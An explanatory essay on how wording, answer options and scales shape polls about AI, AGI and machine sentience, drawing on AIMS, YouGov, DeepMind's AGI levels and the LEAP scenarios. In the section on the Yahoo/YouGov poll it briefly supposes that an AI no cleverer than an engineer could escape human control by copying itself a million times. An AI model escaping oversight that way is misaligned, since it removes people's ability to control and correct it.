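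In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a manager or a machine made a decision about an employee. The stories used six terms for the machine. Overall, participants trusted the machine more, and thought its decisions fairer, when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" rather than "artificial intelligence". But the effect depended on the decision. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six when the machine evaluated the employee's work and the worst when it assigned him a maintenance job. A pollster therefore can't correct for a term by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

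The story came from an earlier study, which had found no significant difference in trust whether a manager or an algorithm assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with the terms "computer program" and "robot", but found significantly less trust in the machine than in the manager with "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system" and "sophisticated statistical model". They conclude that the choice of term can determine whether a study appears to confirm an earlier one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only about 44 people read each version of each story. With groups that small, the result can reach significance for one term and not for another even if people trust both about equally.

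*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". Preferring a term is different from thinking the machine is cleverer, but a pollster who describes ChatGPT as "a chatbot" should expect the description to affect some answers.

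The verbs in a question may also affect answers. *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics say language attributing human characteristics to AI sets misleading expectations. A question about whether AI "thinks" or "understands" exposes respondents to that language before they answer.

### Fixing the subject or leaving it open

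Naming a system lets all respondents judge the same thing, and readers of the poll can compare the answers with what the system could do. But the question becomes outdated. A poll about a 2023 model is of little use for understanding views of AI in 2026, and a pollster who switches to a newer model has changed the question.

Even when a question names a system, that system may change between polls. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times, so people asked about "ChatGPT" three years apart are judging different software. The name "GPT-4" is more precise, but fewer people know which version they have used, and hardly anyone will remember its abilities years later.

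An open question such as "Does any existing AI qualify?" never needs updating, which makes it attractive for tracking opinion. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, and counts YouGov's robot question among the few sources. But the meaning of an open question can change even if its wording doesn't. In January 2021, when YouGov's American series began, few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay. People asked about "robots" today may include such chatbots, or may think of walking machines.

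Changes in AI and changes in people's standards can also cancel out. Suppose two polls, three years apart, got these invented results:

| Does it count as AGI? | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| Any existing AI | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |

The result for the open question, in the first row, stayed at 20%. The answers about GPT-4, which hasn't improved in the meantime, suggest that people now expect more of an AGI or have forgotten what GPT-4 could do. Comparing the two questions also shows that, if people do expect more, enough of them must think newer systems are AGI to keep the first result steady.

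The AIMS wording is a partial solution. The researchers specified robots/AIs "that exist in 2023", which left the choice of system open but made the date explicit, so respondents should not have counted a machine they expected the following year. The answers don't show which machine people had in mind, but researchers could add a follow-up question asking those who say yes to name one.

In a series of polls, it is probably best to keep an open question that includes the year and ask a separate random group about a specific model. When that model becomes obsolete, the pollster can ask one random group about the old model and another about the new one in the same wave. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of the next change in the results comes from changing the name.

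## Yes-or-no questions, graded levels and other answer options

Even when a question names one system and one date, respondents have to fit their opinion into the answers offered. Someone who thinks ChatGPT writes as well as a professional but plans no better than a child may have a clear view of its abilities and still not know whether to call it an AGI. A yes-or-no question forces them to choose, while a graded scale, which is a set of ordered answers or capability levels, lets them say how far they think AI has progressed.

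### The cut-off behind a yes

To answer yes or no to whether AI has reached AGI, respondents must judge both how capable AI is and how capable it must be to count as AGI. Their answer shows whether they think AI meets their standard, but not where they set it.

In this invented example, 100 people each rate the best existing AI on a five-level scale, according to how it compares with people at most mental tasks.

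| Level | How AI compares with people | People choosing this level | "Yes" if AGI starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to an unskilled person, or slightly better | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | At least as good as half of skilled adults | 25 | 60% |
| 3 | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults | 20 | 35% |
| 4 | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults | 10 | 15% |
| 5 | Better than everyone | 5 | 5% |

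If all 100 people put the cut-off at level 2, 60 of them say that AGI exists. If they all put it at level 4, only 15 do, even though their opinions of AI are the same.

Real respondents would use different cut-offs. Suppose half use level 2 and half use level 4, regardless of how highly they rate AI. The poll then shows

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15% = 37.5%.

As with different meanings of "AGI", a change in the mix of cut-offs would move this figure without anyone changing their mind about AI.

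A person who answers yes can have a lower opinion of AI than a person who answers no. Someone who places AI at level 3 but requires level 4 for general intelligence will say no, while someone who places it at level 1 and requires no more than that will say yes.

If a pollster asks respondents for a level instead of a yes or no, readers can choose any cut-off and work out the share who would say yes, but they can't work out the levels from a result such as "38% said yes".

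### The Google DeepMind levels

Only the numbers of people in the table are invented. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed the levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The paper rates generality separately, as narrow or general. It classed AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only emerging. Respondents would have no good place for either on a single scale from weak to strong.

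Morris and colleagues also place several well-known definitions of AGI on their scale, and the experts' cut-offs are far apart. Two researchers who argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI set the cut-off at "emerging". The definition by Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, best fits "competent". OpenAI's, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to "virtuoso". In the invented sample, 100% would answer yes under the first definition, 60% under the second and 15% under the third.

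A poll that borrowed the levels would be better without their names. Morris and colleagues call a general system at the lowest level an "Emerging AGI", so anyone who chose that answer could be counted as believing in AGI, even though the researchers think many earlier ideas of AGI best match the next level up.

The descriptions also take some effort to apply. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so an AI's programs should be compared with those of programmers. A respondent who overlooks this may put AI at level 4 for writing software because most adults can't write any. A respondent who reads carefully still needs to know how AI compares with skilled people across many tasks, which even specialists find hard to judge. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match, states that existing efforts to measure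 progress lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

A single rating is hardest to give when abilities are uneven. Morris and colleagues thought 2023 chatbots were "competent" at short essays and simple programming but "emerging" at most other things, including mathematics. They assign a system the level it reaches on most tasks. Suppose system A beats every human at 40% of tasks and equals an unskilled person at the rest, while system B equals the median skilled adult at everything. Under this rule, A is "emerging" and B is "competent". A respondent who goes by overall impression, or by the most striking thing each system can do, would probably rate A higher.

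Respondents could also interpret "most" differently, with one taking it to mean 51% of tasks and another 95%. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of it. Combined with five levels of performance, these would give respondents 25 combinations instead of Morris's ten. But the existing levels are coarse. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the general systems of around 2024 were still only "emerging" on Morris's scale, so a respondent who followed the definitions closely would have given the same answer in both years, whatever progress they had seen.

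### A percentage score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. It tests ten mental abilities, such as reasoning, vision, and reading and writing, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

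The total depends on the weights. GPT-5's score would drop to 52% if memory storage counted double and rise to 63% if it didn't count at all. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% while being unable to retain anything new, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

If a poll asked people how close AI is to AGI on a scale from 0 to 100, their answers wouldn't be the same kind of score as GPT-5's 57%, which adds up test results. A respondent who says 57% may mean that AI is a bit over halfway to AGI, that it can do 57% of jobs, or that it is slightly more likely than not to be an AGI already. Asking about the ten abilities separately would be clearer but would require nine more questions.

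There is no well-known poll that offers respondents Morris's levels or asks for a score on Hendrycks's scale, though a smaller one may exist.

The AIMS survey allows a rough comparison of graded and ungraded answers. Anthis and colleagues asked US adults in 2021 and 2023 to rate AI's mental abilities from 0 to 100. The average rating for "having feelings" rose from 33.7 to 36.5, and the average for "experiencing emotions" rose from 34.3 to 36.8. Over the same period, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the shares of people answering yes, no or not sure when asked whether any existing AI was sentient did not change significantly. The graded questions may have picked up shifts in opinion that were too small to change people's answers to the ungraded one.

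The evidence for this is thin. Anthis and colleagues report both rises as highly significant, but by their published standard errors, each rise is barely larger than the 2.5 points that could be due to chance. Ratings for thinking analytically and being rational also rose, but those abilities have little to do with sentience. Answers to four other graded questions, such as how far the average robot has consciousness, did not change significantly.

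### What a list of options suggests

Graded answers have their own problem, because respondents can treat the list of options as information. In one of the two experiments in *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a low list, which ran from "up to half an hour" to more than two and a half hours, and others from a high list, which started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up from there. Of those given the low list, 16.2% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the high list. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 15 points between groups of this size, so the 21-point gap is good evidence of an effect.

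Schwarz and colleagues (1991) explain that people assume a list of options reflects how the population behaves, with the extremes in the first and last options. They therefore choose an answer by comparing themselves with other people. Someone who considers himself an average viewer but can't remember the exact hours will look towards the middle of either list.

Questions about AGI often use lists too. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* describes a survey connected with a 2011 conference on AGI, which asked when AGI ("however I define it") would arrive. Respondents could choose "before 2030", "2030-2049", "2050-2099", "after 2100" or "never". Many of their comments were complaints about the survey's structure, suggesting more or different options. With this list, anyone expecting AGI in 2029 had to choose the earliest option. A pollster today might offer "already exists", "2026–2027", "2028–2029", "2030–2034"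 and "2035 or later", which puts 2029 in the middle and makes it look like a moderate opinion.

If answer options affect estimates of AGI's arrival as they affect reported hours of television, the newer list would produce earlier dates. The effect could be larger for AGI, since people have some memory of what they watched last night but can't use memory to date a future event. Specialists who have already settled on a date would presumably be harder to influence. A pollster could test this by giving each list to a random half of the sample and comparing the shares who expect AGI before 2030, which is a boundary in both lists.

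Asking people to choose from a list of probability bands can also affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers a very similar question but let them write any number, and the median was 5%. The Harvard study lists the bands as one possible reason for the gap, along with a change to the wording, the two years between the surveys and an audience that had chosen to attend. The audience is probably the main reason, but bands do lose information at the low end. If the lowest band runs from 0% to 20%, an analyst who uses midpoints records a belief of 1% as 10%.

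### "Not sure" and middle answers

Schuman and Presser found with their question about the courts that many more people admit to not knowing when the question invites them to. They also found that many more people choose a middle position when the question offers one than when they have to volunteer it. In polls about AI, a middle answer such as YouGov's "about the same" can be a respondent's exact opinion, and without it that person has to pick a side.

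Offering a "not sure" option can greatly change how many people give one answer and barely change how many give another. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked whether any existing robots/AIs were sentient, and 18.8% of people answered yes, 42.2% no and 39.0% not sure. They also asked people to guess how many years it would be until robots/AIs were sentient, with options for "already" and "never" but not for "not sure". On that question, 20.0% said it had already happened. The 1.2-point difference is about 14 people out of 1,169.

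That is surprisingly small, because nearly four in ten people had lost the answer they preferred. If they had split between yes and no in the same proportions as everyone else, about 31% of the sample would have said "already" (18.8 / 61.0). Most of them must have entered a number of years instead, which makes sense for someone who doubts that today's AI is sentient but thinks it could be before long. People could also have switched in both directions, which the totals wouldn't show.

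The share of people answering "never" was much less stable between questions. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" available, 23.8% said that it never could. Only 10.0% chose "never" when asked for a number of years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13.8% of the sample said that AI could never be sentient and then either gave a date for it or said that it had already happened. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have read the opening words of the question about years, "If you had to guess", as a request to put their doubts aside.

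The AIMS questions about AGI also asked for a number of years without offering "not sure". If people behaved the same way there, the missing option would have barely raised the share who thought AGI already existed. But it would have added many near-term guesses from people with no real opinion, and the two-year median for AGI would include those guesses.

### When people call everything likely

Many polls ask people to agree or disagree with a series of statements. Some respondents tend to agree whatever the statement says, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. In one of Schuman and Presser's split-ballot experiments, a majority of one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while a majority of another agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Since the groups should have held much the same opinions, some people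 would evidently have agreed with either statement.

In a milder example from the 2023 AIMS supplement, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The two figures add up to 105.1%, so at least 5% agreed with both. They could have sincerely believed both, since people who control a powerful AI might use it to kill everyone.

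The overlap is larger in a poll that YouGov ran for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* gives the share of 1,770 US adults who called each of five statements somewhat or very likely:

| AI will… | Likely |
|---|---|
| continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| become advanced enough to help with problems like curing cancer | 60% |
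| become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| destroy humanity | 53% |

At least 24% of respondents (61 + 63 − 100) must have said it was likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it will become too intellectually advanced to control. The figure could be as high as 61%, and it would be about 38% if the two answers were unrelated.

The statements can both be true, although an AI too clever for people to control sounds like one that has surpassed them. A machine no cleverer than a good engineer could escape control by making a million copies of itself, and people already fail to control many criminals of average intelligence. Respondents may also have understood "human intelligence" to include wisdom or feelings, which they thought a machine would never have, however good it became at outwitting people.

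A person can also call two incompatible outcomes "somewhat likely" without being inconsistent, because the phrase has no fixed meaning. The probabilities of incompatible outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be over 50%. But a person could give each outcome a 40% chance, call both somewhat likely, and have 20% left for something else.

Agreement bias may also explain these results, but research on agree-or-disagree questions can't settle whether it does, because YouGov offered degrees of likelihood. People may tick "somewhat likely" to politely go along with any statement that doesn't sound absurd. That habit would produce similar figures for very different statements, and all five statements got between 53% and 64%, even though they range from curing cancer to the end of humanity. The figures would also be similar if people sincerely expected AI to be powerful but had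 no idea what it would do.

YouGov could separate these explanations by giving a random half of the sample the reversed statement, that AI will surpass human intelligence. If far more than 39% called it likely, at least one of the two figures would have to include people who would agree with either statement or who call anything with a decent chance "likely". Making respondents choose which of the two outcomes is more likely would avoid both problems.

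Android Central introduces the poll by saying that most Americans responded that AI will surpass the ability of ordinary people, but the 61% figure would support the opposite headline equally well. The claim that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity is even weaker. It depends on counting people who said "somewhat likely", and 53% is only 3 points over half. That is about the margin of error if this poll was as imprecise for its size as YouGov's July 2026 poll.

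### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

Answer options can be full descriptions of the future. In a LEAP survey published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". It asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The survey had no "none of these" option. A capability counted if some AI had it at no more than the cost of a human professional and with about the same reliability, even if no one was using it.

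*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post of November 2025 that its author has since updated several times, quotes the slow scenario in full. By the end of 2030:

- AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.
- It reviews scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways.
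- It makes three-minute songs that listeners judge to be as good as a major record label's.
- Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- No car can drive itself in all conditions.

In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself.

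The critic's main objection is that even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it, so a panelist who expects progress to stall has no suitable answer to choose. The critic also notes that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect household robots of this sort until mid-2032. Schwarz's research lends some support to the objection. A list that begins with "slow" implies that this is what a sceptic would expect, and panelists who would have predicted less progress may raise their forecasts.

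One of the LEAP report's authors, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this, and that other LEAP questions cover the extremes. The author also said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. According to the author, some people held the opposite view to the critic's and thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, which another commenter found hard to believe.

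That disagreement is probably a bigger problem for the question than the missing option. The slow scenario mixes software, songs, research and dishwashers, and a panelist has to decide how much each counts. Two panelists could agree on what every machine can do and still answer differently. One who is impressed by AI's programming could think the world of 2025 was already past "slow", while one who is waiting for the robots could think "slow" was years away. Morris's levels have the same difficulty.

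The critic also objected to how the institute reported the answers. The institute wrote in its summary that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. But the panelists had predicted shares of a vote, which differ from probabilities. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

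Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 70% chance that the panel will divide 60–30–10 between slow, moderate and rapid, and a 30% chance that it will divide 0–20–80. The expected share for slow is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 0% = 42%,

but the panelist is 70% sure that slow will get the most votes. The 42% is a probability only in a narrow sense, as the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "slow". It would equal the chance of slow progress itself only if the panel were bound to agree unanimously and correctly. It is also unclear whether this panelist would answer 42%, the average of the two possibilities, or 60%, the more likely one.

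The report's author defended treating the answers as probabilities that reality will best match each scenario, arguing that asking people to predict a panel's verdict is an established technique and lets the institute reward accuracy. The author agreed that the summary should have included the words "best matching". In December 2025 the critic noted that the institute had gone further and changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

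The rewording corrects how the answers are described, but nobody has shown whether the three options influenced them. A commenter argued that the results gave no sign of it, and the critic correctly replied that the effect of a question's wording can't be measured from one version alone. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves after 2025. If the new option took support only from "slow", panelists had been reading "best matching" as the report's author intended. If the expected share for "rapid" also fell, the original list had been raising their forecasts.
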